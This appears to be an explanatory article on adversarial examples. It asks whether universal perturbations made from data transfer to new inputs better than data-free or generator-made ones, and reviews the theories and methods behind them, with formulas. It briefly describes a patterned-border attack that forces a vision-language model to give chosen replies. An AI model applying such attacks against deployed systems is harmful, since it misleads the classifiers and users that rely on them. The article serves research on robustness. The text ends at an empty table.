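# Do adversarial examples made from data transfer better to new inputs than those made from a model, and how can the claim be tested?

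## What the claim says and the terms needed to test it

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered or built so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. In the best-studied case, an attacker changes the brightness of a photograph's pixels slightly enough that a person barely notices, and an image classifier that had recognised the picture gives it a different label. Researchers study adversarial examples because attackers might use them against face recognition or self-driving cars, and because they offer evidence of how the models work.

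An attacker can make an adversarial example using real inputs, the inner workings of a model, or both. Real inputs might be expected to help, because a pattern fitted to real photographs should also work on photographs the attacker has never used. *Fast Feature Fool* (2017), which introduced a way to make reusable attacks without any images, states that methods that use a dataset "are expected to demonstrate higher fooling rates" on that dataset but are less effective on different data. Whether the claim is true therefore depends on what "from data", "from a model", "new" and "better" mean. Published work uses these words loosely, so two papers can seem to disagree when they are measuring different things.

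### One classifier and one picture

GoogLeNet is a neural network that sorts photographs into the thousand categories of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. Its input is a picture $x$, represented as a list of brightness values between 0 and 255. The network returns a score for each category, and its label $f(x)$ is the category with the highest score. A loss function $L$ measures how badly the scores fit the correct label $y$.

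The gradient of the loss with respect to the picture, written $\nabla_x L$, gives the rate at which the loss changes as each brightness value in the picture increases. An attacker uses it to change the pixels so that the loss rises, while leaving the network's parameters fixed. Training uses the gradient with respect to the parameters instead, and adjusts them to lower the loss.

The simplest attack of this kind, the fast gradient sign method, takes a single step. Apart from a final clipping operation, it has the following form in the review by Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*:

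$$x^{adv} = x + \epsilon \cdot \operatorname{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(f(x), y)\right)$$

For each value in the picture, the attacker finds whether brightening or darkening it raises the loss, then moves it by $\epsilon$ in that direction. With $\epsilon = 10$, a value of 120 becomes 110 or 130. $\epsilon$ is the perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make to an input. Most studies of reusable patterns use a budget of 10 out of 255, but Wang and colleagues use 16 in their benchmark, so success rates from the two are not directly comparable.

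Two models can play a part in an attack. The source model is the one whose parameters or outputs the attacker uses in the calculation, and the attacked model is the one on which the attacker tries the result. Both may be the same copy of GoogLeNet. They differ when the attacker has no access to the attacked model and works on a stand-in. (Many papers say "surrogate" for the source model and "victim" or "target" for the attacked one.)

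The usual measure of success is the fooling rate. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) defined it as the proportion of images for which the model's label changes when the attacker applies the perturbation. This definition doesn't use the true label, so an image that GoogLeNet originally misclassified counts as fooled if its label changes, even to the correct one.

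"Fooling rate" has other definitions too. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks* (Gu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) gives two. Its list of terms defines the fooling rate as the percentage of images that the attacked model misclassifies. Its section on evaluation defines it as $Q/P$, where $P$ is the number of examples that fool the source model and $Q$ is the number of those that also fool the attacked model. If an attacker perturbs 1,000 pictures, fools the source model with 800 of them, and fools the attacked model with 400 of those 800 and none of the rest, then $Q/P$ is 50%, although only 40% of the pictures fooled the attacked model. Under the misclassification definition, an attack that changes nothing has a fooling rate equal to the classifier's ordinary error rate. From here on, "fooling rate" means the share of labels that change.

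### What can carry over to a new input

The gradient in the formula above depends on the picture, and nothing in the calculation favours a perturbation that would also work on other pictures. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues describe ordinary perturbations as "specifically crafted for each data point independently", so an attacker has to compute a new one for each picture. When they took a perturbation fitted to one randomly chosen picture and added it to the ImageNet validation images, it fooled the classifier far less often than a pattern of similar size built to work on many pictures.

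Such perturbations can stop working even on their own picture if they are shifted. Park, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations*, computed perturbations that steered a ten-category classifier towards a chosen label, then moved each one sideways or up and down over the picture it came from. After a shift of more than eight pixels, the success rate fell to 10%, the chance level for ten categories.

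The claim makes little sense for ordinary adversarial examples, even though they are "made from data", because each perturbation is fitted to a single input. A reusable pattern computed without photographs would transfer to new inputs better than a perturbation fitted to one photograph, but only because it was designed to. A fair test needs to compare two reusable patterns, one made from data and one made from a model.

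A universal perturbation is the simplest such object: a single pattern meant to fool a model when the attacker adds it to almost any input. Given $n$ pictures, the attacker looks for one pattern $\delta$ that raises the average loss over all of them. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization*, write the standard objective as

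$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L\left(f(x_i+\delta),\, y_i\right)$$

where $\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon$ means that no brightness value changes by more than the budget, and $y_i$ is the label that the model gives the clean picture. With $n = 1$ this is an ordinary adversarial example. Park and colleagues accordingly treat universality as a constraint on a familiar problem, namely that one perturbation must serve every input.

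A generator is a neural network that takes in a picture and returns a perturbed version of it, or takes in random numbers and returns a pattern. Its parameters are reused for new pictures, though the perturbation may differ from picture to picture.

Adversarial examples can also carry over in a looser sense, when a second model is trained on them and what it learns affects how it handles new inputs. Park and colleagues trained a model on pictures whose only link to their assigned labels came from the perturbations, then measured its accuracy on ordinary test pictures. This accuracy is a different quantity from a fooling rate, and the two might not rank attacks in the same order.

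### New inputs, new datasets, new models

"New" can refer to the picture, to the collection it comes from, or to the model under attack.

The mildest kind of new input is another image from the same distribution. Zhang and colleagues make their patterns from 10,000 ImageNet training images, or from 500 in a harder setting, and test them on the 50,000 validation images. They call success on this test "cross-sample universality". The test is valid only if the images are held-out inputs, meaning that the attacker did not use them to compute the attack, tune it, or decide when to stop.

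Even then, data-driven methods may have an advantage that a real attacker would lack. Mopuri, Ganeshan and Babu (2018), in *Generalizable Data-free Objective for Crafting Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, object that the original work on universal perturbations assumed access to the attacked model's training data, and call such tests "semi white-box". Their objection concerns how realistic the threat is. Researchers can still test the narrower question of whether using real inputs makes perturbations work better on unseen images of the same kind.

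Transfer is harder when the new input is a picture from another dataset. *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations* (2019) trains a generator on paintings or comics, then uses it to attack classifiers of natural photographs. The paintings and comics are proxy data, meaning inputs that stand in for the attacked model's training data. Success in this setting helps show how little the attacker's data need to resemble that training data.

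Finally, the attacked model can be new while the picture stays the same. Most of the literature uses "transferability" in this sense, and both Wang and colleagues and Gu and colleagues define it purely as success on a model other than the source. As with a held-out input, a model no longer counts as unseen if it helped to choose a setting of the attack. *NAT* (2025), which tests generators on 41 ImageNet-trained networks and separately across domains, points out that two earlier generator methods needed a held-out model to choose which layer of the source network to attack.

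An attack can succeed on new models and still fail on new inputs. Park and colleagues found that ordinary single-picture perturbations, when applied to the pictures they were made for, fooled a second network more often than universal ones did. But these single-picture perturbations fail after a shift of a few pixels. Ranking attacks by their success on new models therefore gives only weak evidence about their success on new inputs.

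Some tests change both the data and the model. *Fast Feature Fool* cautions that data-driven patterns become less effective on different data, but it is referring to networks trained on other datasets. These networks have different parameters even when the architecture is similar, so a drop in the fooling rate could come from the new images or the new model.

### Two meanings of "from the model"

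"Made from a model" can mean that the attacker computes the pattern from the source model without using real inputs in the optimisation, which is called a data-free attack. Mopuri and colleagues feed the pattern alone through a trained network and adjust it until the network's layers respond as strongly as possible. Lee, Song and Son (2025), in *Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation with Pseudo-semantic Prior*, start from random noise and use crops of the developing pattern in place of photographs.

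In the other meaning, a generative network produces the attack. This can use as much real data as a data-driven attack, or more. In *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018) trained a network to generate images of digits and faces, then searched its possible outputs for images that a classifier would mislabel. They trained the generative network on all of each dataset, including the test images, but trained the classifiers only on the training images. The standard data-driven attack, a pattern fitted to training images, would have used less real data than this model-made one.

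Another reason the attacks of Song and colleagues fall outside the main comparison is that they are whole images, which can be shown to a new model or used for training but can't be added to a new input. There is no original picture to stay close to, so the basic version has no perturbation budget. Song and colleagues instead had to pay five people per image to confirm that it looked like the intended digit.

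*Comparative Evaluation of Recent Universal Adversarial Perturbations in Image Classification* (Weng, Luo and colleagues, 2023) lists 17 universal attacks. Eight use a generator, and six of those learn from the attacked model's own kind of training data. The other nine optimise a pattern directly, and four of those learn from that kind of data. Using a generator is therefore separate from working without data, and only two of the listed attacks do both. Even an attack listed as using no source data may use real pictures, as does the method that learns from many paintings and comics.

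The table sets out what some of these attacks take from each side.

| Attack | Taken from a model | Real inputs involved | What carries over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues | Decision boundaries of the source model | 10,000 training images | One pattern |
| Mopuri and colleagues, version with images | Layer responses of the source model | A subset of the training images | One pattern |
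| Mopuri and colleagues, version with noise | Layer responses of the source model | Mean and brightness range of the data | One pattern |
| Mopuri and colleagues, basic version | Layer responses of the source model | 1,000 unrelated images, only to decide when to stop | One pattern |
| Lee and colleagues | Layer responses and outputs of the source model | None in the optimisation | One pattern |
| *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations* | Outputs of a source classifier | Paintings or comics | A generator |
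| Song and colleagues | Outputs of the attacked model | All parts of the dataset, to train the generator | Finished images only |

Every row has an entry in the model column. Perturbations can be made from data alone, but nobody proposes this as a serious attack. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tried the average of the ImageNet pictures as a control, and it did much worse than their universal pattern. The contrast is therefore one of degree, between attacks that use a model plus many relevant inputs and attacks that use a model plus few or none. The three versions from Mopuri and colleagues help test this contrast because they vary the data while keeping the aim of the optimisation the same.

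### The quantity to estimate

Fix the attacked model $f$, the budget, and the distribution of pictures. Let $A(x)$ be the picture $x$ after the attack, which for a universal perturbation is simply $x + \delta$. The fooling rate of $A$ on new inputs is the probability that a fresh picture changes its label:

$$R(A) = P_x\left[f(A(x)) \neq f(x)\right]$$

The claim is then about the difference

$$D = E\left[R(A_{\text{data}})\right] - E\left[R(A_{\text{model}})\right]$$

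where $A_{\text{data}}$ is a data-driven attack and $A_{\text{model}}$ is either a data-free attack or a generator attack. These are two comparisons with two values of $D$, and averaging them together would blur the distinction just drawn. The cleanest starting point is to let the source model and the attacked model be the same, so that only the inputs are new.

The expectation $E$ is an average over repeated runs of each method, with fresh random choices each time and, for the data-driven attack, a fresh draw of pictures. One run is not enough to estimate it. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues obtained five clearly different patterns for GoogLeNet just by shuffling the order of the same images. Testing one pattern on 50,000 pictures measures its fooling rate precisely (at a rate of 80%, the standard error is below 0.2 percentage points if the pictures are independent), but doesn't show how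 much the rate might differ for the next pattern.

Before running the test, the experimenter has to decide how large a difference would matter. Suppose the threshold is 3 percentage points. An estimate of 9 points, with an uncertainty interval from 5 to 13, would support the claim. An estimate of half a point, with an interval from −1 to 2, would count against it, because any advantage would be too small to matter. An interval entirely below zero would also count against it, because the data-free or generator attack would be doing better. An estimate of 6 points, with an interval from −2 to 14, would be inconclusive.

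The claim that data-driven attacks are better can be tested only if it states how many inputs they use, and any verdict applies only to that number. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues fooled GoogLeNet on 78.9% of the validation images with a pattern made from 10,000 images, and on a little over 30% with one made from 500. A data-free attack with a fooling rate of 50% would do worse than the first pattern and better than the second.

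### A high rate and a small gap are different things

Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation through Gradient Aggregation*, treat making a universal perturbation as a learning problem, because the attacker has a limited sample of pictures and wants the attack to succeed on unknown ones. By this analogy, an attack has a generalisation gap, which is the fooling rate on the inputs used to make it minus the rate on held-out inputs. For the GoogLeNet perturbation made from 10,000 pictures, these rates are 80.8% and 78.9%, a gap of 1.9 points.

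An attack fitted to very few images can succeed far more often on those images than on new ones. *Semantic Router* (2025) reports an attack on LLaVA, a model that takes in images and text and replies in text. The attacker fits a single patterned border that makes the model give chosen replies. With 10 training images, the attack succeeded on 100% of those images and 10% of new ones. With 50, it succeeded on 96% and 95%. The attack counted as successful only if the reply matched the attacker's text exactly, which is stricter than requiring a changed label, so these figures illustrate overfitting but are not comparable to fooling rates.

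Transfer should be judged by the fooling rate on new pictures, not by the gap between that rate and the rate on the pictures used to make the attack. Judging by the gap would favour data-free attacks, which are computed without inputs and so have none to overfit. At most, their fooling rate might be slightly inflated on the pictures used to decide when to stop. A small gap doesn't show that an attack works well on new pictures. Random noise has no gap either, yet in tests by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, random patterns changed the labels of only 10% of the validation images, while a universal perturbation of the same overall size changed 85%. Suppose a data-driven attack fools the model on 90% of the pictures it was made from and 80% of new ones, while a data-free attack fools it on 60% of any pictures. The data-driven attack has the larger gap, but its fooling rate on new pictures is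 20 points higher.

An attack made without input data can still have a high fooling rate. The data-free patterns of Lee and colleagues fooled the networks they were computed on for 89.95% of ImageNet validation images, averaged over five networks.

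## What theories of adversarial examples predict

One plausible reason data-free attacks work is that the source model learned from photographs, so its parameters already contain much of the information an attacker would get from those photographs. Whether real inputs add anything depends on what a perturbation exploits, which researchers still dispute. They developed most of their theories to explain perturbations fitted to a single picture, so deriving a prediction about reusable patterns often takes an extra step.

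### Patterns that predict labels but mean nothing to people

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) that attacks exploit real regularities in the data. A classifier trained only for accuracy will use anything that predicts the label. Some of these signals, such as ears or a tail, are visible to people. Others are patterns too faint for people to see, and a small perturbation can reverse them.

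Their definition starts with a feature, which is any function $g$ that turns a picture into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With two classes labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label, so that $E[y \cdot g(x)]$ is clearly above zero. It is robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst perturbation $\delta$ that the budget allows:

$$E\left[\min_{\delta} \; y \cdot g(x+\delta)\right] \geq \gamma \quad \text{for some } \gamma > 0$$

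A useful feature is non-robust if an attacker can push this average below zero. Such a feature helps the classifier on ordinary pictures but misleads it on attacked ones.

Ilyas and colleagues tested whether attacks use such features, starting with an ordinary classifier for CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories. For each training picture, they chose a target class, added a small perturbation that made the classifier predict that class, and relabelled the picture to match. A slightly altered picture of a dog might be labelled "cat". They then trained a new classifier on these pictures alone and tested it on clean pictures with their correct labels.

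The new classifier learned something useful from the perturbations, which it should not have done if they had exploited meaningless quirks. With randomly chosen targets, it labelled 63.3% of clean pictures correctly, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for normal training. When a fixed rule gave each class one other class as its target, it scored 43.7%. On a reduced version of ImageNet, accuracy was 87.9% with random targets, 64.4% with fixed targets and 96.6% with normal training.

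The fixed rule gives a lower score than random targets but stronger evidence. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, explain why using a feature that equals 1 for cats and −1 for dogs. A perturbation that can change this feature by only 0.1 can't reverse its sign, but can move it slightly towards the target class. When targets are random, that small change is the only link between the feature and the new labels, and a classifier could learn from it. Under the fixed rule, visible features consistently indicate the wrong class, so a classifier that relied on them would do badly on clean pictures. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment and got 62.0% with random targets and 33.4% with the fixed rule.

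The theory predicts that networks trained on similar data should pick up similar features, so an attack that reverses those features in one network should work on others. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on relabelled pictures made with the network ResNet-50. Attacks made with ResNet-50 most often fooled the designs that had learned most from these pictures.

Models that learn different features can have different weaknesses. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017) compares a linear and a quadratic classifier of handwritten digits. Attacks on one normally worked on the other more than 60% of the time. After the experimenters added an artefact at the two centre pixels, both classifiers remained vulnerable, but to different perturbations.

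The prediction is weaker for new inputs than it looks. If a feature is linear, $g(x) = w \cdot x$, then adding $\delta$ always changes it by $w \cdot \delta$, so the same pattern works on every picture. Features in deep networks are not linear, and a change that lowers a feature on one picture may raise it on another. A feature can therefore be easy to reverse with a separate change for each picture but hard to reverse with a single pattern for all of them.

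Park and colleagues found evidence of this when they repeated the relabelling experiment with universal perturbations on ten broad ImageNet categories. The new classifier's accuracy on clean pictures was 23.2%, compared with 74.5% for single-picture perturbations. Accuracy was 34.3% when they fitted each perturbation to 16 pictures and 19.1% when they fitted it to 256. Repetition may explain part of the drop, since a network can learn to recognise a repeated pattern without learning anything about clean pictures. Still, universal perturbations seem to draw on these features much less than single-picture perturbations do.

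The theory does not predict that data-driven attacks transfer better than data-free ones. The features come from the data, but a trained source model has already learned them, so an attacker might extract them from either the data or the model.

### Flaws peculiar to one network

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, replied that attacks can also exploit accidents of training that have nothing to do with useful features. To find such attacks, Nakkiran trained a network $f$ on CIFAR-10, then ten more networks $f_1, \dots, f_{10}$ of the same design from different random starting points. An ordinary attack looks for a perturbed picture $x'$ that makes $f$ give the target class $t$. Nakkiran added a second term to the loss that the attack minimises:

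$$L(f(x'), t) + \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} L(f_i(x'), y)$$

The added term is small when the other ten networks still give the correct label $y$. Reversing a feature that all the networks use would make the term large, so the search tends to find weaknesses that only $f$ has.

With a budget of 8/255, ordinary attacks succeeded 99.6% of the time on $f$ and 52.1% of the time on a freshly trained network. Nakkiran's attacks succeeded 98.6% of the time on $f$ but only 0.8% of the time on the fresh network.

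A new classifier trained on Nakkiran's attacks also performed poorly on clean pictures. In the fixed-rule version of the relabelling experiment, its accuracy was 2.5%, compared with 23.7% for a classifier trained on ordinary attacks. Guessing would give 10%. The classifier trained on Nakkiran's attacks scored lower than that because it had learned to recognise the visible objects and give them the shifted labels, which it did for 75.9% of clean pictures.

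Nakkiran also built a problem that has no non-robust features under any reasonable definition. Each picture is all black or all white, with slight pixel noise, and 10% of the pictures have the wrong label. A simple classifier can solve this problem and withstand very large perturbations. But after a network was trained on 10,000 of these pictures until it fitted even the wrong labels, tiny perturbations changed its answer on almost every test picture.

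Nakkiran raises a more basic objection, that the definition of non-robust features is vacuous. For any robust feature, one can define a non-robust one that agrees with it on all real data and differs only on inputs that never occur, so every dataset has non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues accept that their formal definition allows odd cases, including features that mix a useful robust part with a useless fragile one. They answer with their experiment, which is better evidence for their view than the definition is. They argue that classifiers trained on the relabelled pictures would have failed on clean ones if attacks had exploited only such mixtures.

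The two sides largely agree on the main point. Nakkiran writes that whether adversarial examples are features or bugs "depends on how you find them". Engstrom and colleagues say they claimed only that many attacks would remain if the flaws were removed, not that all adversarial examples come from useful features. They also count Nakkiran's result as support for their theory, because attacks that carry no useful features failed to transfer, as the theory predicts.

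How often an ordinary attack exploits a flaw depends on its budget. Crawford and colleagues trained four more copies of the attacked CIFAR-10 network and counted a successful perturbation as a likely flaw if it barely changed the copies' average output. With their loosest threshold, a tenth of the typical distance between clean pictures of the two classes, 39.6% of successful attacks qualified at a budget of 3 out of 255, but only 0.2% did at 8 out of 255. Universal perturbations usually have a budget of 10, which suggests that they seldom rely on such flaws, though the study tested only single-picture attacks.

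Their work also hints at how attacks behave on new inputs. They flipped, cropped, rotated and recoloured attacked pictures, moving the picture and the perturbation together (Park and colleagues had moved only the perturbation). Ordinary attacks still produced the target class 95.1% of the time. Attacks built by Nakkiran's method did so 3.9% of the time, and the original label came back 85.7% of the time. An attack that fails on a slightly altered copy of its own picture probably won't provide a pattern that works on thousands of others.

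### When the pattern outweighs the picture

Single-picture perturbations and universal ones may work in different ways. Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations*, compared what the picture and the perturbation each contribute to a network's output. They recorded an ImageNet classifier's list of category scores for a picture alone, $s(x)$, for a perturbation alone, $s(\delta)$, and for the two added together, $s(x+\delta)$. Then they calculated how closely each of the separate lists tracked the combined one, using the Pearson correlation:

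$$r = \frac{\operatorname{cov}\left(s(\delta),\, s(x+\delta)\right)}{\sigma_{s(\delta)}\;\sigma_{s(x+\delta)}}$$

A value near 1 means the scores rise and fall together across the categories, and a value near 0 means they are unrelated. Replacing $s(\delta)$ with $s(x)$ gives the picture's share.

To check whether the correlation tracks influence, they added together 1,000 random pairs of photographs. In 445 pairs, the network gave the sum the same label as one of the photographs, and in 96% of those cases that photograph had the higher correlation. The correlation is less informative about the other 555 pairs, where the sum's label matched neither photograph's.

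Zhang, Benz and colleagues then added a universal perturbation designed to make the network VGG19 classify images as "sea lion". The scores for the combined image followed those for the perturbation alone, and their correlation with the photograph's scores was close to zero. A person would see the photograph and hardly notice the pattern. Random noise did not have this effect. Even when the noise had a standard deviation of a tenth of the brightness range, the correlation between the photograph's scores and the combined scores was 0.91. They conclude that universal perturbations contain features of their own and that "images behave like noise to them".

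The effect was weaker for universal perturbations with no target class. It reversed for perturbations made for a single photograph, where the combined scores were closer to the photograph's than to the perturbation's, even though the label changed. Such a perturbation seems to work only in combination with its own photograph, which would explain why it fails on others. The main analysis uses one photograph and one target class, with further cases in a supplement, so the size of the effect is less certain than its direction.

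*Universal Adversarial Perturbations are Not Bugs, They are Features* (Benz, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), a shorter version of the work, presents the finding as an extension of Ilyas and colleagues' view. This seems to conflict with the 23.2% that Park and colleagues found because the two groups use "feature" differently. Benz and colleagues mean a pattern that strongly affects a network's scores. In the relabelling experiment, a pattern counts as a feature only if learning it helps to classify clean pictures. A pattern can strongly affect the scores even if a new classifier gains very little from learning it.

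If the picture is only background, the attacker's choice of pictures should matter little. A pattern fitted to one set of photographs should work on new ones, and photographs from another collection should serve almost as well as the attacked model's training data. Zhang, Benz and colleagues report roughly this for three substitute collections, but plain white images and random noise gave weaker patterns, so the choice still matters somewhat. This counts against the claim that relevant data are needed, and a data-free attack could still work if it finds a good enough substitute. None of this bears on new models, because the correlations describe the scores of a single network.

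### The cost of fitting to few inputs

Statistics gives a prediction that doesn't depend on what the perturbation exploits. Suppose an attacker draws up a list of $K$ candidate patterns, tries them all on $n$ randomly drawn pictures, and keeps the one that fools the model most often. Let $\hat{R}_k$ be the fooling rate of candidate $k$ on those pictures and $R_k$ its rate on new pictures from the same source. For any one candidate, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, limits the chance that the two differ by $t$ or more:

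$$P\left(|\hat{R}_k - R_k| \geq t\right) \leq 2e^{-2nt^2}$$

The attacker keeps a candidate because it did well, and it may have done well by luck. A guarantee therefore has to hold for every candidate at once. The chance that at least one of them is off by $t$ is no greater than the sum of the separate chances, $2Ke^{-2nt^2}$. Setting this equal to a small probability $d$ and solving for $t$ gives a limit on the generalisation gap that holds with probability at least $1-d$:

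$$\text{gap} \leq \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2K/d)}{2n}}$$

With $K = 1{,}000$ and $d = 0.05$, the limit is about 10 percentage points for 500 pictures and 2.3 points for 10,000. The limit shrinks with the square root of the number of pictures, so using 20 times as many divides it by about 4.5. With 500 pictures and a single candidate, the limit would be 6 points, so choosing among a thousand candidates adds about 4 points.

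The same reasoning also supports using data. The chosen pattern can look at most $t$ better than it is, and a rival on the list can look at most $t$ worse. So no rival on the list can beat the chosen pattern on new pictures by more than $2t$, which is 4.6 points with 10,000 pictures and about 21 with 500. If a data-free method produces a pattern on the list, that pattern can do better than the chosen one by at most this amount, but there is no such limit on how much worse it can do.

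Real attacks adjust a pattern step by step, using the pictures to decide each step, whereas the derivation assumes that the attack chooses from a list fixed beforehand. Letting $K$ count every pattern the budget allows would cover all possibilities, but it makes the limit too large to be useful. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 brightness values, and each can change by any whole number from −10 to 10, so $K$ is $21^{150528}$. With 10,000 pictures, the limit is then 479 percentage points, although no gap can exceed 100.

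An optimiser can exploit some of that freedom. In *Multi-attacks*, Fort (2023) searched for one perturbation that would push each of many pictures into its own target class, picked at random from 1,000. The search succeeded on every picture in batches of up to about 160. On new pictures with random target classes, the same perturbation would succeed one time in a thousand, so the gap between the original and new pictures would be almost 100 percentage points. Fort's perturbations exceeded the usual budget of 8 out of 255, and an ordinary universal attack is much easier because it only needs to change labels.

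The effective number of candidates in a real attack lies between these extremes, but the formula cannot be used to find it. The measured gap of 1.9 points for the GoogLeNet pattern made from 10,000 pictures is close to the 2.3 above, but this is little evidence for the formula because $K$ = 1,000 was an arbitrary choice. The formula applies strictly when an experimenter chooses among saved patterns using pictures that were not used to make them. Otherwise, it is a guide to how the gap should shrink as $n$ grows, which experiments with different sample sizes can check.

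### How much room a network gives each class

The most recent account is geometric. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, consider all possible inputs that a network assigns to a class with more than 90% confidence. Most of these look like random noise to a person. To sample the region, they started from random noise and changed it until the network was confident of the class. They then estimated the region's dimension, roughly the number of independent directions in which its members vary:

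$$\text{dimension} = \frac{\left(\sum_j \lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}$$

Here $\lambda_j$ is the variance of the samples along direction $j$. The result is the number of directions if the samples vary equally along all of them, and 1 if they vary along only one.

A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 brightness values. The region a standard network assigned to each class had about 3,060 dimensions, while real photographs of that class had about 10 by the same measure. On ImageNet, the numbers were over 130,000 and about 20.

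A region that extends in nearly every direction should lie close to any given picture. Salvatore and colleagues illustrate this with a region shaped like an ellipsoid with $m$ dimensions, placed at random in a space of $N$ dimensions where every coordinate runs from 0 to 1. The expected squared distance from a random point is approximately

$$\frac{N-m}{6} + \max\left(0,\; \sqrt{\frac{m}{6}} - R\right)^2$$

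where $R$ is the ellipsoid's effective radius. The first term covers the directions in which the region has no width. In each of them the point has to travel the whole way, and the average squared difference between two random numbers from 0 to 1 is 1/6. The second term is what remains if the region is too small to reach the point in the other directions. In their example with 3,072 dimensions, the squared distance falls from about 500 for a region with few dimensions to about 50 for one with all of them.

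Salvatore and colleagues compared 18 networks that differ in how well they withstand attacks. The more robust networks had regions with fewer dimensions, and random points lay further from those regions. Even in the most robust network, the regions had about 250 dimensions per class. These results are correlations, and training a network to resist attacks could change both quantities without one causing the other. Salvatore and colleagues also object that useful non-robust features alone would not explain why the whole region shrinks in robust networks.

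A region can have many dimensions and still fill little of the space. A model can't assign an input to two classes with more than 90% confidence each, so the ten regions where it is that confident in a class don't overlap and can't all fill most of the space. The low fooling rate of random patterns also suggests that random changes don't usually land in such a region.

The account explains why every picture has some small perturbation that changes its label, but a universal perturbation has to move thousands of different pictures out of their correct regions. Knowing the size of the regions isn't enough to predict whether such a perturbation exists, whether real pictures help to find it, or whether it would work on another network.

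The table compares the predictions. In the first two columns, the attacked model stays the same, and "another dataset" means the attacker's pictures come from a different collection than the test pictures.

| Account | New inputs from the same dataset | Another dataset | New models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks exploit useful non-robust features | Success if one pattern reverses the feature on most pictures; no ranking of data-driven and data-free attacks | No prediction | Success on models that learned the same features |
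| Attacks exploit flaws of one network | No firm prediction; failure on altered copies of a picture suggests poor transfer | No prediction | Failure |
| The universal pattern outweighs the picture | Success, with little dependence on which photographs the attacker used | Nearly the same success with substitute photographs | No prediction |
| Finite-sample bound | A gap that shrinks as the number of pictures grows; a data-driven attack close to the best on its list | No prediction | No prediction |
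| Class regions with very many dimensions | A small perturbation exists for each picture; no prediction for a reusable pattern | The same as for new inputs | No prediction about transfer |

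## How to make attacks from real inputs

The fast gradient sign method takes a single step, using the gradient at the original picture. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recalculates the gradient after each one. Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues (2018), in *Universal Adversarial Training*, describe it as one of the strongest attacks on single pictures. The attacker starts from a small random perturbation and repeats

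$$\delta_{k+1} = \operatorname{clip}_{\epsilon}\left(\delta_k + \alpha \cdot \operatorname{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(f(x+\delta_k),\, y)\right)\right)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size, and $\operatorname{clip}_{\epsilon}$ limits the total change to each value to the budget $\epsilon$. With a step of 1, a budget of 10 and no initial perturbation, a brightness value of 120 rises by 1 per step as long as brightening raises the loss, until clipping stops it at 130. If the gradient changes sign before then, the value starts to fall, whereas a one-step attack can't change direction.

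To make one pattern for many pictures, the attacker replaces the gradient for a single picture with the average over a batch $B$:

$$\delta_{k+1} = \operatorname{clip}_{\epsilon}\left(\delta_k + \alpha \cdot \operatorname{sign}\left(\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{i \in B}\nabla_x L(f(x_i+\delta_k),\, y_i)\right)\right)$$

Suppose brightening a pixel raises the loss at a rate of 3 on one picture and lowers it at a rate of 1 on another. The average is +1, so the attacker brightens the pixel in both, even though this weakens the attack on the second. Such compromises help explain why universal perturbations need larger budgets. Shafahi and colleagues note that a budget of 2 can often do considerable damage to an ImageNet classifier when each picture gets its own perturbation, whereas universal attacks usually use 10.

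### The original algorithm

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues did not use an average loss. Their algorithm builds the pattern $v$ one picture at a time:

1. Start with a blank pattern and take the first picture.
2. Add $v$ to the picture. If the label already changes, go on to the next picture.
3. Otherwise, find the smallest extra change that gives the picture a different label:

$$\Delta v_i = \arg\min_{r} \|r\|_2 \quad \text{such that} \quad f(x_i+v+r) \neq f(x_i)$$

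4. Add $\Delta v_i$ to $v$, clip the result to the budget, and go on to the next picture.
5. After each pass through the pictures, measure the fooling rate on them, and stop once it exceeds a chosen target.

Step 3 uses an earlier method called DeepFool, which Kühne and Tödtli (2020), in *Combining Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, explain through the linear case. If the boundary between two categories lies where $w \cdot x + b = 0$, the shortest way to it from $x$ is

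$$r = -\frac{w \cdot x + b}{\|w\|_2^2}\, w$$

With $w = (3, 4)$ and $w \cdot x + b = 10$, the step is $(-1.2, -1.6)$, which has length 2. A network is only roughly linear near a picture, so DeepFool repeats the calculation until the label changes. Clipping in step 4 can make the pattern fail on pictures where it had already fooled the network, so the algorithm needs several passes.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that changes computed for separate pictures have a lot in common, so adding them up doesn't just produce noise. For each of many pictures, they computed the smallest perturbation that would change its label, then extracted the 100 directions that best summarised these perturbations. A random pattern built from those directions alone fooled the classifier on nearly 38% of a separate set of pictures, compared with 10% for an unrestricted random pattern of the same size. If a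 classifier is vulnerable to the same directions on different pictures, a modest sample can reveal directions that also work on new ones.

They then made a pattern for each of six networks from 10,000 ImageNet training pictures, ten per category on average, with a budget of 10.

| Network | Fooling rate on the 10,000 pictures used | Fooling rate on the 50,000 validation pictures | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
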